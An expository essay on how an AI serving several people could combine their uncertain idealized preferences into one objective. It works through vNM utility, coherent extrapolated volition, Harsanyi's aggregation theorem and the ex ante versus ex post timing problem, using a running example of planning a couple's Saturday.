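# Combining many people's uncertain idealized preferences into one AI objective

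## What the AI has to combine, and the three kinds of uncertainty involved

Preference aggregation is the task of turning what several people want into one ranking that a single decision-maker can act on. Economists and philosophers study it in social choice theory, the mathematical theory of collective decisions. An artificial intelligence (AI) that serves many people also needs a way to do this, and its task is harder than counting votes because its designers may want it to follow people's idealized preferences, meaning what each person would want with more knowledge, more thought and the character they wish they had. Nobody can observe these preferences directly, so the AI has to act on probabilities about them. It must average over its uncertainty and combine preferences across people, and the order of these two steps can change what it does.

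Suppose Maya and Tom ask an AI assistant to plan their one free Saturday together. The options are a concert, a hike and a long dinner at home. Maya asks for the concert and Tom for the hike. But Maya often says she wishes she were an outdoor person, and Tom often says he wishes he cared about music. The assistant can't tell whether they say these things out of politeness, or whether a more reflective Maya would choose the hike and a more reflective Tom the concert. It gives each reading a probability of one half. Both would find dinner acceptable under either reading.

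Much of the writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, states a goal that covers this case. The usual version, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes and then criticizes, is that an AI acting on behalf of several people, its principals, should maximize the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), for example, a robot watches several people act, infers what each of them values, and then does whatever maximizes a social aggregate of the inferred values. Some systems aggregate even though nobody set out to design a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that common training methods compress many people's judgements into a single numerical reward, and that the learned objective settles conflicts between those judgements one way or another. The goal of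 maximizing aggregate preferences doesn't specify what to do when the inference leaves more than one possibility, as it does with Maya and Tom.

### Putting preferences into numbers

A preference is a ranking of options. Maya prefers the concert to dinner if she would pick the concert over dinner. To handle risk, decision theorists extend the ranking to lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with given probabilities, such as a coin toss between the concert and the hike. They assign each outcome a number, called its utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

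In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, outcomes can be assigned numbers whose expected value ranks lotteries as she does. These numbers are her von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities. The first condition is that she can compare any two lotteries, and the second is that her preferences never run in a circle. The third is that if she prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same chance of some third thing into both does not reverse her preference. The fourth is that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

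We can infer a person's utilities from their choices. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with fruit. It assigns 1 to someone's favourite, a banana, and 0 to their least favourite, a coconut. Now suppose they can have either a strawberry for sure or a lottery between a banana and a coconut. The utility of the strawberry is the probability of a banana at which they find the two options equally good. Maya's scale works the same way, but runs from 0 to 10. Suppose she was only being polite about the outdoors, so that the concert is her favourite and gets a 10, while the hike comes last and gets a 0. If she finds dinner for sure exactly as good as a lottery with a 40% chance of the concert and a 60% chance of the hike, dinner gets a 4.

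The choice of 10 and 0 was free. Double every number and add 30, and the new scale describes the same Maya:

| | Concert | Dinner | Hike | Coin toss between concert and hike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 10 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Second scale | 50 | 38 | 30 | 40 |

She prefers the coin toss to dinner on both scales. Multiplying by any positive constant and adding any constant preserves her ranking, and Mongin and Pivato stress in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that no other change keeps the expected-utility formula intact. For example, cubing the utility of every lottery would also preserve Maya's ranking, but the number for a lottery would no longer be the average of the numbers for its outcomes.

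The arbitrary zero and unit do no harm for one person, but they cause problems when two people's utilities are added. If Tom's scale also runs from 0 to 10, with the hike on top, the concert and the hike tie. Doubling only Maya's numbers makes the concert win 20 to 10, though neither person has changed their mind. So adding requires a normalization, a rule that fixes the zero and unit of each utility function. It also requires a view about what the numbers measure. They come from choices among risks, and Mongin and Pivato describe a long dispute among economists over whether they also measure how strongly a person wants something. There is still a good case for adding. The essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* calls normalizing and then adding the most obvious way for an AI to merge people's preferences, and cites Harsanyi's theorem against other approaches.

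### From what people ask for to what they would want

The idea that a helper should sometimes look past the request did not start with AI. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi separates a person's actual preferences, which show in choices and statements, from their informed preferences, the ones they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, a man named Ron has pneumonia and wants drug B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Drug A is the best, and B would do nothing for him, so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi wanted welfare economics and ethics to use informed preferences, though he acknowledged that, unlike actual preferences, they are theoretical constructs that cannot be directly observed.

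Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, acts on what humanity would want after idealization, where those wishes agree. He starts from a case as simple as Ron's. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, which is empty, because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

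Extrapolating a volition means asking what a person would want under several improved conditions. The first is that they "knew more", which is all that Fred's case requires. The second is that they "thought faster". Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a much simpler one. The third is that they were more the person they wish they were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but he is acting from hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The fourth condition is that people "had grown up farther together". People form their values partly by living and arguing with others, so the person to extrapolate is not the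 one you'd become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell. Yudkowsky also wants the procedure to count only the desires that people would want it to count, and he allows their extrapolated wishes to rewrite or replace the procedure.

The conditions get less and less like opening a box to look for the diamond. The diamond's location has one answer that anyone can check, but a person might turn out in many different ways after years of learning and argument. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible Freds, educated until they could write the code of an AI, would probably write different AIs. He introduces three quantities to describe what can go wrong, but he calls them ad hoc and expects something more principled to replace them.

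*Spread* is unpredictability. Perhaps anyone can say only that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, because the outcome may be truly random, depend on unknown facts, or be too hard for anyone to compute. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when you would not want a banana if you were given one but would complain if you weren't. *Distance* is how far the result is from your present self, which depends on how hard it would be to explain to you. You would readily agree with a result at a short distance, need long education and argument before agreeing at a medium distance, and find the result incomprehensible at a long distance.

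Of these, only spread translates directly into a probability distribution over possible values. Muddle is a more serious problem, because a muddled person may have no vNM utilities at all. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal in an online encyclopedia of alignment, gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No assignment of numbers can represent these preferences, and being more certain about the person would not help. The standard formulas also have no term for distance. An AI could be nearly sure that Maya's remote future self would want something, and the formulas would give that wish full weight no matter how baffling the present Maya found it.

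The 2004 text gives no formula for combining people's volitions. It says coherence should reflect their "balance, concentration, and strength" rather than a simple majority, with added caution where spread is high. Arbital gives an everyday example in which two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. In that case, you should bring a kind they would both like. If there is none, you should bring one that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and "flip a coin or something to decide who wins".

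*Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), like CEV, replaces people's revealed preferences with an idealized target, but it objects that CEV still defines the correct answer as whatever humanity would want, which requires solving the entire extrapolation problem. It proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish may override. The aggregation problem remains despite both criticisms. If extrapolation has no single endpoint, or if nobody can compute it, an AI that cares about idealized preferences still has a set of candidates and some degree of confidence in each.

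### Facts, values and other people's beliefs

Some notation makes the rest exact. Number the people 1 to n and write i for any one of them. A value hypothesis h is one complete guess about what everyone's idealized preferences are, and p(h) is the probability the AI gives it. The probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1. U(i,h,x) is the utility of option x to person i if h is true. For the Saturday plan:

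| Hypothesis h | p(h) | Person i | Concert | Hike | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They were being polite | 0.5 | Maya | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| | | Tom | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| They meant it | 0.5 | Maya | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| | | Tom | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Each hypothesis covers both people because guesses about different people can hang together. In this case, if Maya was being polite, so was Tom.

*Uncertainty about facts* concerns the world outside anyone's values: whether it will rain on the hike, or which box holds the diamond. Let s stand for a possible state of the world, p(s) for the AI's probability of it, and xₛ for the outcome of x in that state. If the value hypothesis carries no information about the weather, then

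U(i,h,x) = Σₛ p(s) U(i,h,xₛ)

which is ordinary expected utility. This kind of uncertainty gives little trouble when the AI averages for one person, since a vNM scale comes from that person's own attitude to lotteries. It can still matter for the order of the steps. The formula has already averaged over the weather before anyone combines Maya with Tom, and someone who wants to combine people separately for each state of the world must put the pair (h,s) wherever h appears below.

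*Uncertainty about values* is the AI's uncertainty over h, and it complicates both steps. Averaging Maya's 10 under one hypothesis with her 0 under the other assumes that both numbers are on the same scale. But the vNM theorem provides a scale for only one set of preferences at a time, and the polite Maya and the sincere Maya have different preferences. So the AI needs a normalization across hypotheses as well as across people. The table stipulates one. In the combining step, the conflict between people also depends on the hypothesis, since Maya gains and Tom loses from the concert under one and the reverse is true under the other.

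The people themselves may have *differing beliefs*. In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each assigns a utility of 0 to getting no cake, 20 to half and 30 to the whole, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot plans to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan to an even split, which gives each of them 20. They both prefer it only because their beliefs about the colour differ. If they assigned the same probability to red, their expected utilities would add up to 30, so they could not both exceed 20.

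This kind of disagreement is a problem for the ex ante method defined below, which needs an expected utility for each person and so must use either that person's probabilities or the AI's. An AI that always uses its own probabilities avoids this problem but has to defend them. Idealization may narrow the disagreement, since people who knew everything the AI knows would at least share its evidence. But people can also disagree about values. For example, Tom may be far more confident than Maya that she would come to love hiking. Mongin and Pivato explain that economists make a related distinction, using "risk" when the probabilities are given as part of the problem and everyone uses the same ones, and "uncertainty" when each person brings their own. Here "uncertainty" has its everyday meaning.

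### Average first, or combine first

A social welfare function W turns everyone's utilities into one number for the group. It might add them up, take the lowest, or do something in between.

Ex ante aggregation first works out each person's expected utility over the AI's uncertainty, and then combines across people:

Ex ante value of x = W( Σₕ p(h) U(1,h,x), …, Σₕ p(h) U(n,h,x) )

Ex post aggregation first combines across people under each value hypothesis, and then takes the expected value of the results:

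Ex post value of x = Σₕ p(h) W( U(1,h,x), …, U(n,h,x) )

For the concert, Maya's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and so is Tom's. The ex ante method therefore applies W to (5, 5). The ex post method applies W to (10, 0), where Maya is happy and Tom is not, then to (0, 10), and averages the two results. For dinner, both methods apply W to (4, 4), since neither person's utility from dinner depends on h.

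Each method has a matching unanimity requirement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The ex ante Pareto principle applies to options whose results are still uncertain:

If Σₕ p(h) U(i,h,x) > Σₕ p(h) U(i,h,y) for every person i, then the group ranking puts x above y.

If the AI uses people's own beliefs, each person's probability pᵢ(h) replaces p(h). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a slightly stronger form, which only requires x to be at least as good as y for everyone and better for someone.

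The ex post Pareto principle applies only to final outcomes, with the value hypothesis settled and no facts left open:

If U(i,h,x) > U(i,h,y) for every person i, then under h the group ranking puts x above y.

In welfare economics, the labels "ex ante" and "ex post" also include an assumption about who maximizes expected utility. Mongin and Pivato's ex ante criterion combines the ex ante Pareto principle with the assumption that individuals maximize expected utility. Their ex post criterion combines the ex post Pareto principle with the assumption that the social observer, an imagined judge who ranks options for the group, maximizes expected utility.

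In the Saturday plan, Maya and Tom each have an expected utility of 5 from the concert and 4 from dinner, so the ex ante principle requires the assistant to rank the concert higher. The ex post principle doesn't rank the two options, because on either hypothesis one of the two people prefers dinner. The assistant can also be certain that if it books the concert, one of them will have a Saturday worth 0, though it doesn't know which one. Some philosophers and economists would not let the ex ante principle decide a case like that. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who rely on the principle themselves, cite several who accept it for certain outcomes but reject it for uncertain prospects.

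## Harsanyi's theorem: why the group's utility must be a weighted sum

The ex ante Pareto principle ranks the concert above dinner, but it also has much broader consequences. In his aggregation theorem of 1955, Harsanyi proved that if you accept the principle and also rank risky options for the group by expected utility, you must rank them by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. This rules out ranking options by how the worst-off person fares, or adding a bonus for outcomes that treat people alike.

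### The premises

The theorem concerns lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM conditions.
2. The group ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
3. The group ranking respects unanimity about lotteries. If everyone finds two lotteries equally good, so does the group (Pareto indifference). If one lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, the group ranks it higher (strict Pareto).

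The first premise gives each person i an expected utility U(i,p) from any lottery p. The second gives the group one as well, G(p). The conclusion is that there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

G(p) = a₁U(1,p) + … + aₙU(n,p) + b

The constant adds the same amount to every lottery, so it never affects the ranking.

Harsanyi's second premise deserves more suspicion than he gave it. Mongin and Pivato report that he called his philosophical assumptions "almost trivial", and economists do use expected utility and the Pareto principle every day. But while a person has reasons to satisfy the vNM conditions in running her own life, it isn't obvious that a ranking made on behalf of several people has to satisfy them. The economist Peter Diamond soon objected that it shouldn't have to, because fairness sometimes favours a lottery over each of its possible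 results.

### The proof

Coulhon and Mongin call Harsanyi's own proof faulty in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (1989). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace the fault to an assumption Harsanyi left unstated until 1992, that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. The theorem holds without that assumption. The three-step proof below follows Coulhon and Mongin's.

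*Only the list of utilities matters.* Suppose lotteries p and q give each person the same expected utility. Everyone is then indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the group is too, and G(p) = G(q). Once you know the list of individual expected utilities, nothing else about the lottery can change the group's utility. In other words, there is a function W such that

G(p) = W(U(1,p), …, U(n,p))

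Anyone who cares about equality for its own sake should object at this step, before any algebra. Suppose that in one coin toss, Maya and Tom both get 10 or both get 0, and in another, one of them gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each person expects 5 from either toss, so the group has to be indifferent, even though only the second guarantees an unequal result.

*Mixing makes W linear.* Let u be the list of utilities that p yields and v the list that q yields. Now make a new lottery that gives p with probability λ and q otherwise. Each person has vNM utilities, so the new lottery yields the list λu + (1 − λ)v. The group has vNM utilities as well, so its utility for the new lottery is λG(p) + (1 − λ)G(q). Putting the two together,

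W(λu + (1 − λ)v) = λW(u) + (1 − λ)W(v)

The left side averages for each person and then combines across people, while the right side does these steps in the opposite order. So Harsanyi's premises force ex ante aggregation (left) and ex post aggregation (right) to agree, which is why the formula is a sum.

Two people are enough to see why. The list (5, 5) lies halfway between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and also halfway between (0, 0) and (10, 10). W must therefore have the same average over both pairs:

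W(10, 0) + W(0, 10) = W(0, 0) + W(10, 10)

Rearranged, this becomes

W(10, 10) − W(10, 0) = W(0, 10) − W(0, 0)

Raising Tom from 0 to 10 adds the same amount to the group's utility whether Maya has 10 or 0. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of levels, and mixing also makes half of Tom's rise worth half as much. So each unit of Tom's utility adds a fixed amount, whatever he or Maya already has, and each unit of Maya's adds its own fixed amount. These amounts are the weights. The example uses all four combinations of 0 and 10, some of which may be impossible in practice, but Coulhon and Mongin prove that the formula holds for whatever lists of utilities the lotteries can produce.

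*Strict Pareto makes the weights positive.* Suppose Maya prefers one lottery to another and everyone else is indifferent between them. Strict Pareto then requires the group to prefer Maya's choice. Only Maya's term differs between the two sums, so her weight must be above zero. Pareto indifference alone would allow a negative weight, in which case the group's utility would fall when Maya's rose with everyone else's unchanged.

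This last step needs a pair of lotteries that differ for only one person, and sometimes no such pair exists. Suppose a third friend, Priya, always has utility equal to the sum of Maya's and Tom's. Then weights of 1, 1 and 1 for Maya, Tom and Priya produce the same group ranking as 3, 3 and −1. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) construct a similar case in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. With strict Pareto, a set of positive weights always exists, but it is unique if and only if nobody's utility can be computed from the others' by such a formula.

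### The Saturday plan as a check

Suppose the assistant learns that Maya and Tom were only being polite. Because it is Maya's birthday, the assistant puts the concert at 20 on its group scale and the hike at 10. It would put dinner at 15, because dinner leaves nobody out.

| | Maya | Tom | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Hike | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Dinner | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| 40% concert, 60% hike | 4 | 6 | 14 |

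In the last row, Maya finds the lottery exactly as good as dinner and Tom prefers the lottery, yet the assistant mistakenly ranks dinner higher. The weights that reproduce the group column are 0.5 for Maya and −0.5 for Tom, with a constant of 15. Tom's negative weight means that the group's utility falls when his rises and Maya's stays the same, even though the scale was meant to benefit both of them.

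Any value below 14 for dinner avoids the problem. A value of 13 corresponds to weights of 1.5 for Maya and 0.5 for Tom, and a value of 12 to weights of 2 and 1. If dinner were worth 5 to each of them, both would be indifferent between dinner and a fair coin toss between the concert and the hike, so the assistant would have to give dinner exactly 15, the midpoint of 20 and 10.

### What the theorem leaves open

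The premises don't require Maya's weight to equal Tom's. An AI that gave its owner a weight of a million and everyone else a weight of one would satisfy all three. The size of a weight also means little by itself, because doubling Maya's utility scale and halving her weight leaves every ranking unchanged. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the individual scales so that all the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato point out that no assumption of the theorem justifies this. They prefer his earlier view that each person who ranks options for the group has their own set of weights.

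Harsanyi's theorem deals with one set of preferences at a time, as Coulhon and Mongin stress, so its premises also allow Maya's weight to change when her preferences do. An AI that applied the theorem separately under each value hypothesis could give Maya and Tom equal weights if they were being polite, and Maya five times Tom's weight if they meant what they said.

To get fixed weights, Coulhon and Mongin consider a rule that assigns a group utility function to every possible list of individual utility functions. They also require the group's utility for an option to depend only on the utilities that people get from it. If the concert gives Maya 10 and Tom 0 under one set of preferences, and the hike gives them 10 and 0 under another, the concert and the hike must get the same group utility. The same weights then apply to every list of utility functions. If the rule must also ignore which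 person has which utility function, the weights are equal. But these requirements apply to the numbers themselves, so the rule treats Maya and Tom equally only if someone has already made their utility scales comparable.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe three positions on how the theorem relates to comparisons between people. John Broome held that the theorem presupposes such comparisons. Richard Jeffrey held that you can derive them from it, given a group ranking that people judge to be fair. Jacob Nebel argues that it neither presupposes nor implies them, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. The table above supports this view. The assistant's numbers for the three plans fixed the weights, but they reflected a decision to favour Maya on her birthday and contained no information about whether she enjoys concerts more than Tom enjoys hikes. To get a common scale, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk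 add a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. But applying this principle requires already knowing when two people are at the same level.

Although the theorem doesn't fix the weights, the formula has consequences that many people dislike. Karnofsky (2022), in *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, notes that a benefit to a million similar people must count a million times as much as the same benefit to one of them. For example, protecting one more such person from malaria with a bed net must add the same value no matter how many are already protected. For an AI that serves a very large population, a small convenience for nearly everyone could outweigh a grave harm to one person unless that person's weight is enormous.

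Harsanyi's separate impartial observer theorem does produce equal weights. It starts from an observer who ranks social outcomes without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of ending up as each person, with that person's preferences and circumstances. If this observer has vNM preferences, and ranks the lotteries they would face as any person, such as Maya, just as that person does, then their ranking follows the plain average of everyone's utilities. Mongin and Pivato point out that ignorance of who you will be doesn't obviously justify equal probabilities, and that an observer who has given up all their own preferences may no longer be anyone in particular. The equal weights also depend on the choice of scales, as any weights do.

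### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Harsanyi believed his theorem gave this doctrine a new foundation. The economist Amartya Sen replied that a vNM utility function describes a person's choices among gambles, and that nothing in the theorem connects the function to how well the person's life goes.

An example from Mongin and Pivato shows the gap. Someone prefers a coin toss between $1,000 and nothing to a sure $500. On any vNM scale, the step from $500 to $1,000 is then larger for her than the step from nothing to $500. This difference is only another way of describing her choice between the gamble and the sure thing, so it doesn't show that she wants the second $500 more than the first. Curved transformations, like the cubing of Maya's utilities, keep every ranking, and some of them make the first step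 larger.

Fleurbaey and Mongin identify two objections. John Weymark, an economist who surveyed the debate in 1991, emphasized that the sum depends on which numbers we use to represent each person's preferences. If we apply a nonlinear transformation to each person's utilities, the same group ranking no longer follows their sum. Sen's objection is more fundamental because it would apply even if everyone agreed to use vNM numbers. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, which may have a different scale from vNM utility.

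Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how much this can matter. Suppose welfare has its own scale, and each person's vNM utility is the square root of their welfare. In one outcome, two people have 5 units of welfare each, and in another, one has 10 and the other has none. Total welfare is the same, but the square roots add up to about 4.5 in the first outcome and 3.2 in the second, so a group that follows Harsanyi's formula with equal weights prefers the first. The group satisfies every premise of his theorem but isn't utilitarian, because it gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. The same square roots make each person prefer 5 units for sure to a coin toss between 10 and none. The theorem therefore links two attitudes that people usually discuss separately. If everyone has the same utility function and the same weight, the group must be as wary of inequality between people as each person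 is of risk in their own life.

An AI will face this problem even if it has no theory of welfare. Suppose Maya's and Tom's scales both run from 0 to 10, and dinner is worth 4 to her and 8 to him. With equal weights, the concert and the hike each score 10, and dinner wins with 12. Tom's 8 means that he wouldn't give up dinner for less than an 80% chance of the hike. He may love dinner, or he may just hate taking risks. Under the theorem, the assistant can count his 8 either way. But if the assistant claims that equal weights give Maya and Tom equal consideration, it needs a reason to let Tom's caution determine the choice.

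Harsanyi's defenders reply that extra assumptions can justify treating vNM utilities as measures of welfare. Sen's argument shows that these utilities might fail to measure welfare, and Mongin and Pivato complain that some critics conclude from this that they do fail, which needs separate evidence. Mongin (1994) had already argued that a version of the theorem for changing preferences answers at least one of Sen's major objections. The most direct way to justify the welfare interpretation is to assume that people can compare the sizes of improvements and that these comparisons always match their choices among gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin reject this as an argument for Harsanyi's position because it assumes what he needed to prove.

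Their own argument is less direct. They imagine a utilitarian who has a welfare scale for each person and ranks outcomes that are certain by total welfare. They assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying the vNM conditions and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must also follow a weighted sum of vNM utilities. Total welfare and this weighted sum therefore rank the certain outcomes identically. If the outcomes are varied enough, this can happen only if each person's welfare scale matches their vNM utility, up to the choice of zero and unit. Anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must then maximize a weighted sum of welfare.

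The square-root case shows how strong the assumption about lotteries is. The utilitarian is indifferent between (5, 5) and (10, 0), and between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The second indifference requires equal weights on the two square roots, but equal weights rank (5, 5) above the other two. So this utilitarian can't extend the ranking to lotteries without breaking one of Harsanyi's conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that a utilitarian who accepts those conditions for lotteries must measure welfare by people's attitudes to risk. They don't present this as an argument for accepting the conditions, and they concede that the weights may still be unequal.

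Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks the dispute is about the meaning of "well-being". In her view, the word had no settled scale before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but it was partly indeterminate what would make one improvement twice as large as another. Harsanyi proposed a way to settle this, and there was no other precise quantity for him to confuse it with. Her reading fits the tone of the original exchange, in which Harsanyi dismissed Sen's refusal to call the numbers welfare as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Weymark later granted, in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, though he doesn't accept their proposal as a normative defence of Harsanyi.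 If Greaves is right, the assistant can't discover by further study how much Tom's caution should count, so its designers have to decide.

### Mennen's argument about CEV

In his essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Alex Mennen uses the theorem to challenge anyone who wants an AI to maximize something other than a weighted sum of people's utilities. He weakens the unanimity premise, which makes it seem even harder to reject. In his version, if every person prefers A to B, the AI must too, and there must be at least one pair of options on which everyone agrees.

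He then recovers Pareto indifference from this weaker premise. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. Then everyone prefers a lottery that gives C with a tiny probability and A otherwise to one that gives D with the same probability and B otherwise. The AI must share this preference, however small the probability. The vNM conditions rule out sudden jumps in preference as the probability approaches zero, so the AI can't prefer B to A. Swapping A and B shows that it can't prefer A to B either, so it must be indifferent. Harsanyi's proof then applies, although this weaker premise doesn't by itself guarantee that every weight is positive.

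Mennen concludes that an AI that doesn't maximize a weighted sum will, in some possible choice, act against the wishes of every person it serves. This includes an AI whose objective has an extra term for equality. He adds that equality matters only because people dislike risk, and that their utility functions already reflect this dislike. This claim is weaker than the first, because how cautious Tom is about his own prospects doesn't necessarily show how much he minds Maya having less than he does. Sen's objection applies to anyone who treats the two as the same.

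In the discussion under Mennen's essay, one reader wrote that someone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion should "tell me which of my premises you dislike". The same reader pointed out an unstated premise, a fixed population with fixed preferences, and Mennen added it. This premise matters in practice because if the AI will add up the utilities of everyone alive on some future date, people gain by producing more people who share their values and, as another reader noted, by killing people who don't.

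Other readers disputed the premise that the AI must have vNM preferences. Suppose one agent cares only about turning 90% of the universe into paperclips, and another only about turning 90% of it into staples. Each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight, so both would prefer an AI that tosses a fair coin to choose between paperclips and staples. But if the AI simply chose one, the other agent would get nothing and have a reason to sabotage the project. To keep both agents' support, the AI must strictly prefer the coin toss to each of its results, which is impossible with vNM preferences. One commenter proposed tossing the coin first and then building whichever AI it selects, which would have ordinary vNM preferences. Another replied that the agents themselves would then have chosen the coin toss, so the resulting AI would not embody their joint preferences.

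Mennen defends his unanimity premise by arguing that an AI which violates it would benefit from a patch that makes it take an option whenever that option is best in expectation for everyone. The patched AI would no longer have vNM preferences, so in his view the original was worse than an irrational agent. Someone who already doubts that a group ranking needs vNM preferences can accept the patch without concluding that the group's utility must be a weighted sum.

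A CEV system would also be unsure which preferences it is supposed to add, and the theorem takes them as given. To apply it, you can treat the value hypothesis as part of the outcome, so that "the concert, and they were being polite" is one outcome and "the concert, and they meant it" is another. Once the two possible Mayas share a scale, the theorem applies and the AI must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. But unanimity now means that everyone's expected utility favors the same option, and Maya's expected utility from the concert averages over two possible Mayas, only one of whom prefers it to dinner. If the assistant books dinner, it goes against her average and Tom's, and Mennen would count that as defying everyone. Whether it defies Maya herself depends on whether she would accept that average as her own view, since she is as unsure as the assistant about what she would want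 on reflection.

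## When the order of averaging and combining changes the answer

If the assistant adds up Maya's and Tom's utilities, it ranks the concert above dinner whether it first averages over its uncertainty or first combines their utilities. If it instead ranks each option by the utility of whoever does worse, the order matters. Averaging first gives each of them 5 from the concert, which beats dinner's 4. Combining first gives the concert a 0 under either hypothesis, so the assistant ranks dinner higher.

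It is easier to see why if we assume that the AI uses one probability distribution over value hypotheses for everyone, and that all utilities share a scale across people and hypotheses. Building such a scale raises an ordering problem of its own.

### Why adding works in either order

Let aᵢ be a fixed weight for person i. Then for any option x,

Σᵢ aᵢ ( Σₕ p(h) U(i,h,x) ) = Σₕ p(h) ( Σᵢ aᵢ U(i,h,x) )

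The left side is ex ante aggregation and the right side is ex post aggregation. Both add up the same products, aᵢ × p(h) × U(i,h,x), one for each pairing of a person with a hypothesis. The total is the same either way, just as a table has the same total whether you add it by rows or by columns. With every weight set to 1, the concert's four products are 5, 0, 0 and 5, which total 10, and dinner's are 2 each, which total 8.

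The exchange fails if the weights depend on the hypothesis, as they may when the AI applies Harsanyi's theorem to each hypothesis separately. The ex ante method averages over hypotheses before it combines people, so it can't use a different weight for each hypothesis. The exchange also needs p(h) to be the same for everyone, because the right side multiplies each hypothesis's term by a single probability.

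Harsanyi proved that W must be a weighted sum if the two orders always agree. So if people's utilities can vary freely, every other rule gives conflicting rankings somewhere. The conflict arises when comparing an uncertain option with a sure one that gives each person their expected utility from the uncertain one. The two options always tie ex ante, but under these other rules they don't always tie ex post.

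### Two options that swap places

Mongin and Pivato give an example with two people, A and B, and two equally likely states, which can stand for two value hypotheses.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's utility from m | 9 | 81 | 45 |
| B's utility from m | 81 | 9 | 45 |
| A's utility from m′ | 25 | 64 | 44.5 |
| B's utility from m′ | 64 | 25 | 44.5 |

Option m is slightly better for each person on average, but m′ has a smaller gap between them under either hypothesis. Here is how four rules score the two options in each order:

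| Rule | m, ex ante | m′, ex ante | m, ex post | m′, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 90 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Sum of square roots | 13.42 | 13.34 | 12 | 13 |
| Product | 2,025 | 1,980.25 | 729 | 1,600 |
| Minimum | 45 | 44.5 | 9 | 25 |

Every rule favours m ex ante. Ex post, only the sum does.

Unless the AI uses the sum, either order has an awkward result. An AI that chooses m′ violates the ex ante Pareto principle, since A and B both expect more from m. Mongin and Pivato trace this observation to Roger Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981). An AI that chooses m violates statewise dominance, the requirement that an option is better overall if it is better under every hypothesis. By the AI's own rule, m′ is better under either hypothesis, yet the AI picks m because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

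The unanimity behind m also lasts only while A and B don't know what they would want on reflection. Under hypothesis 1, A gets 9 from m and 25 from m′, so A would want m′. Under hypothesis 2, B would want m′. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) reports an argument by Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve that what matters is whether people agree once the uncertainty is gone, and grants that it has force when the utilities represent the well-being of actual people. Anyone who accepts this argument can let the AI choose m′ despite the unanimous preference for m.

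*A Story of Consistency* (Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos, 2023) proves that, under the conditions below, no rule can treat A and B alike, choose m′, and still avoid the conflict. It considers rules that select one or more options for any set of utilities. The rule must ignore who is who. If some options are best for everyone, it must select only from those. Its selections must not jump when utilities change slightly. Finally, if the rule selects an option under each of two sets of utilities, it must also select that option when a coin toss will decide which set applies and people go by their expected utilities. The only rule that meets all these conditions selects whatever has the greatest plain sum of utilities.

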